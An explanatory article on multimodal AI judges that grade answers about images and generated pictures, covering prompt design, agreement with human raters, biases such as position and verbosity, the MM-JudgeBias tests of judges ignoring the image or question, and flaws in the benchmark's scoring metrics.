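# Structured rubric prompts for AI judges of multimodal outputs

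## How a model judges an answer about an image

A multimodal judge is an AI model that reads text and images and grades another model's output, which may be a written answer to a question about a photograph, chart or scanned page, or a picture generated from a description. Developers use these judges to compare models, check the quality of training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a model produces outputs and learns from the scores they receive. A fault in the judge can therefore spread to a model trained on its scores, because that model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

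The use of models as judges began with text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether strong large language models (LLMs) could replace people in rating chatbots' answers. For images, it began with the benchmark, or standard test set, that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built from 4,414 image-instruction pairs in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (the extra M stands for "multimodal"). They collected answers from six models, had eleven models judge them, and compared the verdicts with human ratings. They also ran an early test of step-by-step judging.

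### What the judge receives and returns

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, write the judge as a function: f(Q, I, R) = y. Q, the instruction or "query", is the question or task given to the graded model. I is the image that came with it, and R is the model's response. The judge returns y, a whole number from 1 to a maximum, which is 10 in their experiments.

In one test item, the question (Q) is what size appears on the tag of the shirt with white text on a black background, and the response (R) is that the size is M. The response is fluent and addresses the question, but it is correct only if the tag in the image shows M. A judge that has not read the tag has no basis for giving a high or low mark.

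People can do this work well, but they are slow and expensive. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) paid professional annotators $85 an hour to compare pairs of model outputs, with three annotators per pair. Three of the benchmark's four tasks required about 17,700 judgements on 5,900 pairs. The team kept 3,000 of those pairs after dropping the ones on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. Simple programs can't replace human judges, because open-ended questions often have no reference answer, and measures of word overlap work poorly even when one exists.

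Zheng and colleagues name two advantages of using a model as a judge: it scales, and it gives reasons along with its score. The reasons deserve some caution. In *RubricRM*, the judge writes out its criteria and scores each one, but Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that users should not take this record as a guaranteed account of what caused the decision.

### The plain prompt

The simplest judge runs on one short prompt. The version that Lee and colleagues used for their main experiments opens by stating that the judge has an instruction, a response and an image. Four directions follow, here in paraphrase:

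1. Write detailed feedback on the response, judging it strictly by how well it follows the instruction.
2. After the feedback, write a score from 1 to 10.
3. Put the feedback and the score under the two headings provided.
4. Write nothing else.

The instruction and response text come next. Lee and colleagues wanted the judge to reason before scoring, so it writes its feedback first.

The prompt mentions the image only in its opening sentence, as something supplied. The four directions don't require the judge to look at the image, describe it or check the response against it, though a capable model may consult it anyway. The only standard is how well the response follows the instruction. If the question is about a shirt's size, "M" follows the instruction whether or not the tag reads M. Lee and colleagues use this prompt as the baseline for their more structured prompts.

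### Scores, choices and criteria

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response without comparing it with another. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and image and picks the better one. Some pairwise prompts allow a tie, but the one in *MM-JudgeBias* requires a choice between A and B. Chen and colleagues also had their judges rank a batch of responses from best to worst.

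Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models. For each question, six models make 15 possible pairs and fifty make 1,225, while the number of separate scores grows in proportion to the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift more than pairwise choices when developers replace the judge with another model.

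The two formats can also contradict each other. A judge may score response A above response B and then choose B when it sees them side by side. *FairJudge* (2026), which presents a judge trained to avoid such conflicts, describes them as common and little explored. The 2023 results for GPT-4 on text suggest that conflicts arise mostly in close calls, at least for that judge. Its scores and pairwise choices agreed in 97% of the cases in which both named a winner, but in only 70% when ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were also counted.

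With any format, the judge can reach its verdict in one step or several. The plain prompt asks for a holistic judgement, which is a single overall verdict. In an itemised judgement, the judge first works through separate criteria. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires rubric items to be explicit, organised, independent of one another and separately checkable. The survey distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each dimension of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. A rubric of yes-or-no items is called a checklist.

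For the shirt, a checklist might ask whether the response names a size and whether that size matches the tag. A judge has to read the tag to verify the match. This is the main reason to expect itemised judging to help with images, though a model can still tick an item without checking the image.

### When the response is itself an image

In the shirt example, the judge checks a text response against an image, but when the graded model generates pictures, the picture is the response. In text-to-image generation, the judge receives a written description and the picture made from it, and has to decide whether the picture shows what was described. In image editing, the judge receives a source picture, an instruction to change it and the edited result, and must check that the model made the requested change and left the rest of the picture alone.

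A model that judges generated images well may not judge answers about images as well. Hu and colleagues tested judges on both tasks, using pairs of responses with known human preferences. GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, picked the human-preferred image in 60.3% of text-to-image comparisons. On reasoning about images, it agreed with the human preference 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5 scored about the same on both tasks, at 70.5% and 70.2%.

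### Agreement with human raters

These percentages measure human agreement, which is how closely a judge's scores or choices match people's. The usual measure is correlation for pointwise scores and accuracy for pairwise choices. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses both, following the 2024 benchmark.

Suppose a person gives four responses the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 6, 8 and 9. The person's average is 5, so their scores differ from it by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The judge's average is 7, and its scores differ from it by −2, −1, 1 and 2. Pearson's correlation multiplies the two differences for each response and adds the products, which gives 14. It then divides that total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(20 × 10), or about 14.1. The result is 0.99, where 1 means the two sets of scores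 rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Yet this judge scored one response 5 when the person scored it 2, and its marks were two points too high on average. Correlation ignores such an offset. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) reports a real but smaller offset in the opposite direction, where the judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human annotators but put the models in the same order. Such an offset hardly matters for ranking models, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether a judge is too generous.

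On the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4V had the highest average correlation with human scores, 0.490. Gemini's was 0.304, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to its giving most responses about 4 out of 5 and rarely a 1 or a 2. The human scores also have limits, since the annotators were six of the paper's authors.

Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of pairs in which the judge and people choose the same response. If they agree on seven of ten pairs, the accuracy is 70%. Guessing gives 50% when ties are not allowed. Hu and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count both verdicts. A judge that always picks the response shown first then gets exactly 50%, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other.

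GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy on the 2024 benchmark was 0.773 without ties and 0.636 with them. These figures can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.490, because pairwise accuracy is on a different scale, where random guessing between two answers scores about 0.5.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends heavily on which pairs the test contains. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied text comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from 70% when the two competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* deliberately favours hard pairs. For its three generation tasks, it ran nine judges over every candidate pair and discarded the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts coincided.

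On the pairs that remained after selection, and on a separately built set of reasoning pairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74–80% depending on the task, while humans scored above 90%. Newer models still trailed humans on generated pictures in August 2026, when Kan and colleagues reported 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.5% for GPT-5.4 on the text-to-image part. The gap is probably smaller on everyday material, because the selection lowered the models' scores by removing pairs that were easy for judges and raised the humans' scores by removing pairs that divided the annotators.

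A judge can agree with human raters on text but not on visual material. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing office work, compared one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human raters on 24 text outputs and 24 visual ones. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their size, was 0.790 for text and −0.259 for visual outputs. With only 24 cases, the negative value is compatible with no relation, so it doesn't show that the judge had the order backwards, but it also gives no sign that the judge could tell better visual work from worse.

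### Biases inherited from text

Some of the disagreement with people follows a pattern. Three biases were familiar from judges of text before anyone tested them on images:

- Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt.
- Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour a longer response even when the extra words add nothing.
- Self-enhancement bias is a tendency to favour responses that the judge model itself produced.

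Early text judges showed biases toward answers based on their order and length. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. They also padded 23 answers by restating a list each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

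Multimodal judges have the same weaknesses. Lee and colleagues repeated the order swap with five of them on 200 samples, and also had them compare each original response with a version padded with filler. Some judges were much more affected by order than others, and padding affected them more than order did. Hu and colleagues found a bias toward images, similar to verbosity bias, in reasoning tasks where a response may include sketches as well as text. Judges were 27.7 to 49.3 percentage points less accurate when people preferred the text-only response than when they preferred the one with pictures.

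Self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own answers, is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues did not call this a bias because they had so little data. A controlled experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult. Lee and colleagues report that multimodal judges also tend to score their own responses higher.

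A judge shows what Lee and colleagues call compositional bias when it relies on part of the input instead of considering the instruction, image and response together. Swapping the order of two responses does not help if the judge has not used the image. Developers have tried several procedures to reduce this bias. The constraints prompt requires the judge to examine the instruction, image and response before writing any feedback. The rubric-derivation prompt requires it to break the instruction into separate requirements and check the response against each one before giving a score. Other developers have the judge record what the image shows before it considers the answer. A judge can also work from a rubric or checklist prepared in advance. For generated images, it can answer small questions about the image's contents one at a time.

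## How judges neglect the question or the image

A judge that scores a correct response 9 out of 10 may have checked it against the image, or may only have found it fluent and sensible. Lee and colleagues tell these cases apart by having a judge score the same response twice, first with the proper question and image, then with one or both missing or wrong. If the score is still 9 without the image, the judge probably didn't rely on the image the first time either.

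### A test set in which every input matters

This comparison works only if a fair judge needs both the question and the image, and a reader can answer many existing questions about pictures while ignoring one of the two. Lee and colleagues built their test set, MM-JudgeBias, by taking images from 29 existing benchmarks and having Gemini 2.5 Pro write three new questions for each image. The images include everyday photographs, charts, tables, scanned documents, app screens, medical scans and geometry problems. The same model ranked the three questions, and twelve human reviewers then chose the best. They failed a question if it conflicted with the image, strayed from its subject area, had no answer, or made sense to answer without looking at the image.

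GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote the responses in balanced shares, so the judges saw answers of varying quality. The set has 1,804 samples, about half of them at the hardest of three difficulty levels. The largest group, with 634 samples, involves extracting information from documents, charts, tables and screens. Another 537 require reasoning, for instance in mathematics or exam problems. Each sample belongs to one of nine tests, with about 200 samples per test. The response is identical in both versions, so it can't cause a difference in score.

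Some weak samples passed the review. In one published example, the question is whether the front of a building meant for large-scale logistics is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The response is that metal is more likely because warehouses usually have metal cladding. Most people would guess the same without the photograph, so a judge that keeps its score when the photograph is removed isn't badly wrong. Samples like this make judges look somewhat more negligent than they are.

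### Nine changes to the input

Three of the tests take something away, and Lee and colleagues group them under the name integrality:

1. A black picture replaces the image. A sound judge should lower its score, because it can no longer verify what the response says about the picture.
2. The question is blank. The score should fall, because the judge no longer knows what the response was supposed to answer.
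3. The picture is black and the question is blank. Only the response is left, and a sound judge has almost no grounds for a good mark.

Two tests, grouped as congruity, supply the wrong material:

4. An unrelated question replaces the original. In one sample, a response about crabs in a food web meets a question about re-sorting a table. The score should drop sharply.
5. An unrelated image replaces the original. The score should drop here too, since the response now describes something that isn't in the picture.

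The last four tests, grouped as robustness, change something that shouldn't matter, so a sound judge should keep its score:

6. A written description of the image follows the question. The image itself is still there, so the description adds nothing the judge couldn't see.
7. A random picture accompanies a task that needs no picture, such as writing a three-sentence fantasy story. GPT-5.1 screened these pairings, and a human check of all 197 found no related pair.
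8. The image looks different but is supposed to mean the same. Software rotates, mirrors or flips it, then applies seven to nine adjustments to properties such as brightness, colour and sharpness.
9. The question, or a keyword from it, appears as printed text in a strip added below the image.

Two of the robustness tests have flaws. Mirroring an image can change its meaning. One published sample for test 8 asks for the slope of a line between two points on a grid, and mirroring reverses the slope's sign, so a judge that changes its score may be right to do so. In a published sample for test 6, the added description is of a bald man in a café, but the image is a table of singers' vocal ranges, so at least one description seems to have come from the wrong picture.

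### What the judges did

The benchmark's two measures both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Bias-Deviation (BD), used for the first five tests, is the share of the possible drop in score that the judge made, so it is 0 if the score didn't change and 1 if it fell to the minimum. Bias-Conformity (BC), used for the other four, is 1 if the score didn't change.

Lee and colleagues tested 26 models as judges, running each three times. Four of the models ran both with and without built-in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so the averages below cover 30 sets of results. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning set to high.

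| Change to the input | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| No question | BD | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Black image and no question | BD | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
| Wrong question | BD | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Wrong image | BD | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Description added | BC | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| Unneeded image added | BC | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
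| Image altered in appearance | BC | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Text printed below the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.908 |

If a response first scored 10, a BD of 0.287 means its score fell to about 7.4. A BD of 0.976, the average for a wrong question, means it fell almost to 1. Judges can spot a wrong question by comparing two pieces of text, and they do it nearly perfectly. To spot a wrong image, they have to compare text with a picture, and the average drop is about half of what was possible. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges' preference for informative answers, similarly reports that adding the image improved judges' accuracy only slightly.

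The low figure for a missing question is weaker evidence of neglect, because responses often repeat the question. In the shirt example, the full response is that the tag on the shirt with white text on a black background gives the size as M. A judge can infer the question from this and then check the tag. That may be why even Gemini 3 Pro, which reacted strongly to a black image, lowered its scores so little when the question was missing. The best result on this test, from Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, was only 0.589.

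Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 differ most when both inputs are removed. On the same scale, a 10 would drop to about 1.1 with Gemini 3 Pro but only to 8.2 with GPT-5.1. The two are almost equally stable under changes that shouldn't matter, so a developer who tested only for stability would see little difference between them. Lee and colleagues suspect that how each company trains its models makes a large difference, since general ability doesn't explain the gap.

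There may be no right score from 1 to 10 for a response without a question or a picture, so Lee and colleagues let three judges decline by answering "N/A". When both inputs were missing, GPT-5 mini did so in 87.3% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in 95.6%. These two judges therefore often do recognise an impossible task when the prompt lets them say so. With a black image and an intact question, however, they abstained in only 8.8% and 16.1% of cases respectively. On the cases GPT-5 mini still scored, its BD was 0.123, hardly better than the 0.111 it had without the option. The lack of an "N/A" option thus explains much of the result in the third test but little of the result in the first.

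### Elephants and a missing spiral

The judges' written feedback shows this neglect. One sample uses a financial report from a Missouri anti-hunger programme of 1971–72. The question asks for the sum of two funding amounts in a note at the bottom of the page, and whether it matches the total in the budget column. The response adds $55,140 and $3,750, gets $58,890 and says that this matches the total.

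In the altered version, a picture of elephants standing in water replaces the report. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, the judge, wrote that the image showed elephants and contained no financial data, but treated this as irrelevant to the task. It checked the addition, found it correct and called the response "fully aligned with the instruction." The amounts could only have come from the report, so the judge could not verify them.

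The plain prompt is partly responsible because it did not direct the judge to mark a response down for a mismatched picture. In its explanation, the judge cited the requirement to assess how well the response follows the instruction.

GPT-5.1 failed in another way on a puzzle where the task was to add up the numbers along a spiral, starting again from zero after every 5. The response listed 1, 2 and 3 after the last 5, for a total of 6. GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10 both with the spiral in view and with a black picture. Its feedback in the second case still referred to the spiral and confirmed that 1, 2 and 3 come after the last 5, so feedback that mentions the image doesn't prove that the judge used it.

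A milder case involves a patterned travel bag attached to a suitcase. Claude Haiku 4.5 doubted the response's claim that this was a laptop bag, because it looked too big in the picture, and gave the response 5 out of 10. When the question included a written description along with the same picture, the judge switched to the text as the easier source and accepted the claim as a reasonable inference from the words "flat, rectangular shape."

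### Reasoning, size and training to judge

Built-in reasoning usually helped. Reasoning first raised the average over all nine tests from 0.670 to 0.747 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.815 to 0.858 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also improved. Flash-Lite's BD with a black image, where most judges are weak, rose sharply from 0.113 to 0.391.

The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose reasoning version scored 0.655 against 0.738 for the standard one. Most of the loss came from the test with both inputs missing, where BD fell from 0.913 to 0.412. Reasoning does not guarantee a good judge either. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.675 and 0.616 at high reasoning effort.

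The effect of size is less clear. Among open models, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 0.539 with 7 billion parameters and 0.566 with 72 billion, a small gain for a tenfold increase in size. The 14-billion version of InternVL3.5 beat both the 8-billion and 30-billion versions, though the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. In the commercial families, the more capable tiers scored higher. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5, which beat Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both versions of Flash. Those models may differ in much more than size, so size may not explain the ranking.

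Developers have also trained models specifically to judge. Lee and colleagues tested two families of these models, Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic, and considered them more reliable than one would expect from their older base models. They didn't test the base models, so the size of the benefit from this training is unknown. The results were modest in absolute terms, ranging from 0.540 to 0.647.

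LLaVA-Critic-72B had the highest BC of any judge on three of the four robustness tests, but also the lowest BD of any judge when the question was missing, at 0.121. With a black image, its BD was 0.147. Its judgments hardly changed in response to irrelevant changes, or even when it lacked the question or the image. The smaller LLaVA-Critic-7B was less steady but reacted more to missing and mismatched inputs, and it had the better average.

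### Evidence from newer judges

All the judges in MM-JudgeBias date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not apply to later models. Two studies from autumn 2026 include newer judges but cover narrower tasks.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would ignore images when the prompt told them to. Rather than grading responses, the judges labelled whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was literal or figurative in each of 200 sentences. Adding a picture of the correct reading still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the opposite reading changed 19.4%. GPT-5.2 was steadier than most, at 10.0% and 9.1%.

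When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went toward the meaning that the picture showed, so the judges weren't simply following the pictures. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image disrupts a judge's decisions, whatever it depicts. Lee and colleagues had found something similar in text-only tasks, where adding a blank image caused most of the score change that an unrelated photograph did. This held for all three judges they tried, although some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

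Judges' agreement with human labels stayed at about 54% whether they were given no picture, a matching picture or a misleading one. Some of their labels changed from right to wrong, but about as many changed from wrong to right. A developer who checks only a judge's average agreement with humans would miss this instability.

The second study, *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows that steadiness can also mislead. It used a simple simulated grid world in which an agent opens doors and handles objects. The judge sees pictures of a run and decides whether the agent completed its mission. For each successful run, the team made a matching failure by changing one thing in the world and replaying the same actions. They also showed the judge the same pictures in two layouts, as one storyboard or as separate images.

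GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time because it rejected almost everything, accepting only 6% of the successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 6% in one layout and 12% in the other. Gemini 3 Flash did much better, telling success from the matching failure in 67% of pairs in each layout. In MM-JudgeBias, judges that neglect the question or the image mostly score too generously. Here two newer judges were too strict, and their scores were no more informative. Zhang and colleagues also found that some judges had trouble reading the pictures, and that the difficulty varied by model.

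### Misreading the picture or following the response

Even weak vision is enough to detect that a picture is black, so a judge that gives full marks anyway either did not process the image or did not use it when scoring. When the verdict depends on a smaller detail, such as the number of objects or the colour of a sign, a wrong verdict could also mean that the judge misread the image.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the term "perceptual judgment bias" for any case in which a judge fails to penalise a response whose visual claims contradict the picture. It distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the judge misperceives the picture and so accepts the false claim. In the second, called response anchoring, the judge can read the picture correctly but accepts the claim anyway.

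The researchers take a correct response and change a visual detail in it, keeping the reasoning plausible. The judge has to rate the correct version above the altered one, and separately answers a direct question about the picture. When the judge ranks the pair wrongly, the researchers count the error as a misreading if it also answers the question incorrectly, and as anchoring if it answers correctly.

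| Judge | Ranked correctly | Misread the picture | Read it correctly but followed the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The first judge is a general-purpose model, the second learned to judge from text-only examples, and the third is the researchers' own. For the first two, more than half of the errors were of the second kind, in which the judge had the ability to catch the mistake but didn't apply it.

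That split may overcount anchoring, because a direct question tells the judge which detail to look at, while a judge comparing two responses has to find the detail itself. In some of the errors counted as anchoring, the judge may never have examined that part of the picture, rather than seeing it correctly and overriding what it saw. A lucky guess on the direct question would also make a misreading look like anchoring.

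The judges picked the correct response more than 80% of the time when the altered response contained faulty reasoning as well as a false detail. Their accuracy fell by over 10% when the false detail was the only error. A judge can spot faulty reasoning in the text and reject the response without consulting the image. A test full of obviously poor answers will therefore overstate how well a judge checks responses against the image.

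It can be hard to tell from a judge's output whether it miscounted the objects in an image or copied the response's count and presented it as its own. In one worked example, the question is which of two flasks has the higher concentration of green particles. The response counts nine in flask A and seven in flask B and chooses A. A human rater gave it 1 out of 5. An untrained judge began its own count, reported nine and seven, and gave full marks. It may have done either. The trained judge counted nine in A and ten in B and marked the response down.

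### Training a judge on false details

To train that judge, the researchers built the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset, which has about 3,000 examples. They started with an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers and kept only preferred answers that matched the known solution. A strong model such as GPT-5 then listed a few facts visible in the picture, like a count, a colour or a position. A model rewrote each correct answer in two ways. One version changed visual details but kept the logic intact, and the other also added a reasoning error. The researchers discarded any rewrite that still ended in the right answer.

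Each example has a known order from best to worst: the correct answer, the one with a false detail, and the one with both faults. The judge's training used reinforcement learning and no human scores. The reward was 1 for the full correct order, two thirds or one third for partly correct orders, and 0 for the reverse.

On Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466 for the version built on Flex-Judge and from 0.419 to 0.457 for one built on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The researchers describe the first gain as 15%, relative to the starting value. Pairwise accuracy without ties rose less, from 0.623 to 0.645 for the Flex-Judge version and from 0.663 to 0.691 for the Qwen version.

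They also describe their judges as comparable to GPT-4o, but the per-dataset results don't support that. GPT-4o's score of 0.439 on the same measure is the plain average of its correlations on the benchmark's 14 datasets. Averaged the same way, the two trained judges score only 0.350 and 0.381, which is still about 16% and 7% better than the untrained models.

The false-detail examples seem to account for a small part of the gain in human agreement. When the researchers trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs, the correlation rose from 0.404 to 0.454. With the same number of examples from their own dataset and the same kind of reward, it reached 0.458, and rewarding the full order brought it to 0.476. The direct test in the table above, where the share of wrong rankings fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, is stronger evidence for the dataset.

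### Why the two failures need different remedies

Telling a judge to look at a picture does little good if it misreads the picture, because it will misread it again, perhaps with more confidence. A rubric doesn't solve this either, because the judge can check the right item and still give the wrong verdict on it. It helps to use a model with better vision, provide a larger or closer view of the relevant part of the image, or have a person check the detail. Training also helps, but the trained judge still fails on very fine details and on pictures that require a sense of three-dimensional space, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the underlying models.

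A better prompt has more room to reduce anchoring errors than misreadings, because the judge can already read the detail correctly when asked about it directly, as it was in the test. If a prompt could make Flex-Judge use every detail it was able to read, its accuracy on these pairs would rise from 76.6% to about 91%, and only the 9.4% of cases that it misread would remain wrong. Real prompts will recover less, because nobody knows in advance which detail of a response is false. Consistent with this difference, training reduced anchoring errors by almost half and misreadings by less than a third.

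Prompts can also reduce neglect of a black or unrelated image. The judge in the elephant case detected that the picture was wrong and lacked only a rule for taking this into account, and the more explicit prompts that Lee and colleagues tried made judges react more to missing images. The order of the steps may matter as much as the instruction. A judge that describes the picture after reading the response can copy its description from the response, as may have happened with the flasks.

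## How sensitivity and stability are measured

Lee and colleagues use Bias-Deviation (BD) to measure a judge's response to changes that should lower its score, and Bias-Conformity (BC) for changes that should not affect it. The formulas show how a new prompt can shift both measures without making the judge examine the image more carefully.

### The two formulas

Call the judge's original score y, its score after the change ŷ, and the top of the scale S, which is 10 here. For the five tests in which an input is missing or mismatched:

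BD = the average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over cases with y > 1

The numerator is the drop in points, or zero if the score did not fall. The denominator is the largest possible drop, from the starting score to the minimum of 1. A drop from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75. A drop from 4 to 1 gives 3/3, or 1, even though it is half as many points. If a third score rises from 6 to 8, that case counts as 0, and averaging the three cases gives a BD of 0.583. BD excludes cases that start at 1 because their scores cannot fall.

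For the four tests in which the change shouldn't matter:

BC = the average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

Here a rise lowers the result as much as a fall of the same size. The denominator is the distance from y to the farther end of the scale. From 9, the farther end is 1, eight points away, so a move to 7 gives 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. From 4, the farther end is 10, six points away, so a move to 6 gives 1 − 2/6, or 0.667.

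A BD of 1 requires the judge to give the lowest score every time an input is missing or wrong. This is harsh for some items, because a response to a puzzle may still contain sound reasoning when the picture is black. A judge that gives such a response a 3 isn't obviously worse than one that gives it a 1.

### Noise passes for sensitivity

A judge can give different scores to the same input on different runs. BD and BC don't correct for this. The arithmetic below, which is not from Lee and colleagues, shows the effect.

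Random variation in a judge's scores can raise BD and lower BC even when the judge ignores the picture. Suppose a judge first gives a response 7, then gives it 5 or 9 with equal probability after the picture is blacked out. A score of 5 is a drop of 2 out of a possible 6, or 0.333, and a score of 9 counts as a drop of 0. BD is the average of the two, 0.167, although the judge's average score is still 7. Both scores are two points from 7, so BC is 1 − 2/6, or 0.667, whereas a judge that gave 7 again would have a BC of 1.

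Noise therefore raises BD and lowers BC. At the extremes, one hypothetical judge gives every response the same score, and another picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random each time.

| Imaginary judge | BD | BC | Average over the nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same score (above 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.444 |
| Random score from 1 to 10 | 0.300 | 0.529 | 0.402 |

The random judge's BD of 0.300 is slightly above the 0.287 that real judges averaged with a black image. Real judges don't score at random, since their BC was far above the random judge's 0.529, but a BD of about 0.3 is weak evidence on its own that a judge detected anything. In the last column, the lowest overall score among the real judges was 0.539, only about 0.1 above the floor set by a judge that never changes its scores.

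Lee and colleagues report that real judges' scores have an average variance of 0.8 between runs, which is a standard deviation of about 0.9 points if they computed it on the ten-point scores. A judge equally likely to give a 7 or a 9 on every run has a variance of 1. If it scored the same input twice, its average BD would be 0.063 and its average BC 0.854. Real judges' average BC was between 0.835 and 0.905 on the four robustness tests, so variation between runs could explain much of their apparent reaction to irrelevant changes. It could also fully explain GPT-4.1 mini's BD of 0.049 with a black image.

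Variation between runs can't fully explain the BC scores. LLaVA-Critic-7B had a variance of 0.0 between runs, yet its BC was 0.824 when the question included a description of the image, so that judge did respond to the added text.

This can be corrected by scoring the unchanged input twice and treating the difference as the noise level. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from the research organisation RAND, includes a test of this kind, though only for judges of text. It submits duplicates of each item alongside rewritten versions, some that should change the verdict and others that shouldn't. In the example with scores of 5 and 9, a repeat with the picture intact would also give a BD of 0.167, and subtracting that noise level would leave zero.

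### A stricter judge gets different marks for the same shift

BC also depends on the judge's starting score. This too follows from the formula and is not a result Lee and colleagues report. A one-point shift from 9 lowers BC by 1/8, or 0.125, because the score could have moved eight points. The same shift from 6 lowers it by 1/5, or 0.2. If a new prompt makes a judge stricter, so that it gives 6 where it used to give 9, each one-point shift lowers its BC by 0.075 more than before.

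BD also rises when the original score is lower. A three-point drop from 9 gives 0.375, while the same drop from 6 gives 0.6. A stricter or noisier judge would therefore produce higher BD and lower BC, and a rubric prompt may make a judge stricter or noisier. Comparing two prompts requires the average original score under each, as well as BD and BC.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges understand the ten-point scale differently. They added a description of each score to the plain prompt, from "completely irrelevant" at 1 to "perfect" at 10, and reran three judges. Overall scores changed by at most 0.016. Differences in how judges read the scale therefore don't seem to explain the main results, though a prompt that changes the judge's standards could have a larger effect.

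### Nine tests in one number

The overall score is the plain average of nine tests: three with missing inputs, two with wrong inputs and four with irrelevant changes. The last group, which measures robustness, makes up 44% of the score, but nearly every judge does well on it, so it separates judges very little. The same is true of the unrelated-question test, one of the two with a wrong input, which almost all judges pass.

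The weighting can decide which judge scores higher. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking scores 0.713 overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning scores 0.706. If each group counted for a third, Haiku would lead by 0.714 to 0.696, because it reacts more strongly to a wrong image and is less steady under irrelevant changes. The best weighting depends on the use. The tests with missing inputs matter most to a developer whose data pipeline sometimes loses images, while the robustness tests matter more to one whose images vary in size and colour settings.

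### Is it fair to force a score?

When Lee and colleagues let three judges answer "N/A" instead of giving a score, the two general-purpose models did so far more often than the specialised one.

| Share of "N/A" answers | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| No question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Black image and no question | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
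| Wrong question | 0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Wrong image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |

All three almost never abstained on the four robustness tests, where the judge had everything it needed, so the option to abstain did little harm in ordinary cases.

The prompt's wording may partly explain the low rate for black images. The prompt allows "N/A" when a response can't be properly evaluated, and its examples are an instruction or response that is unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. It doesn't mention a missing image. A judge that applies the examples literally would give a score because the instruction and response are both intact.

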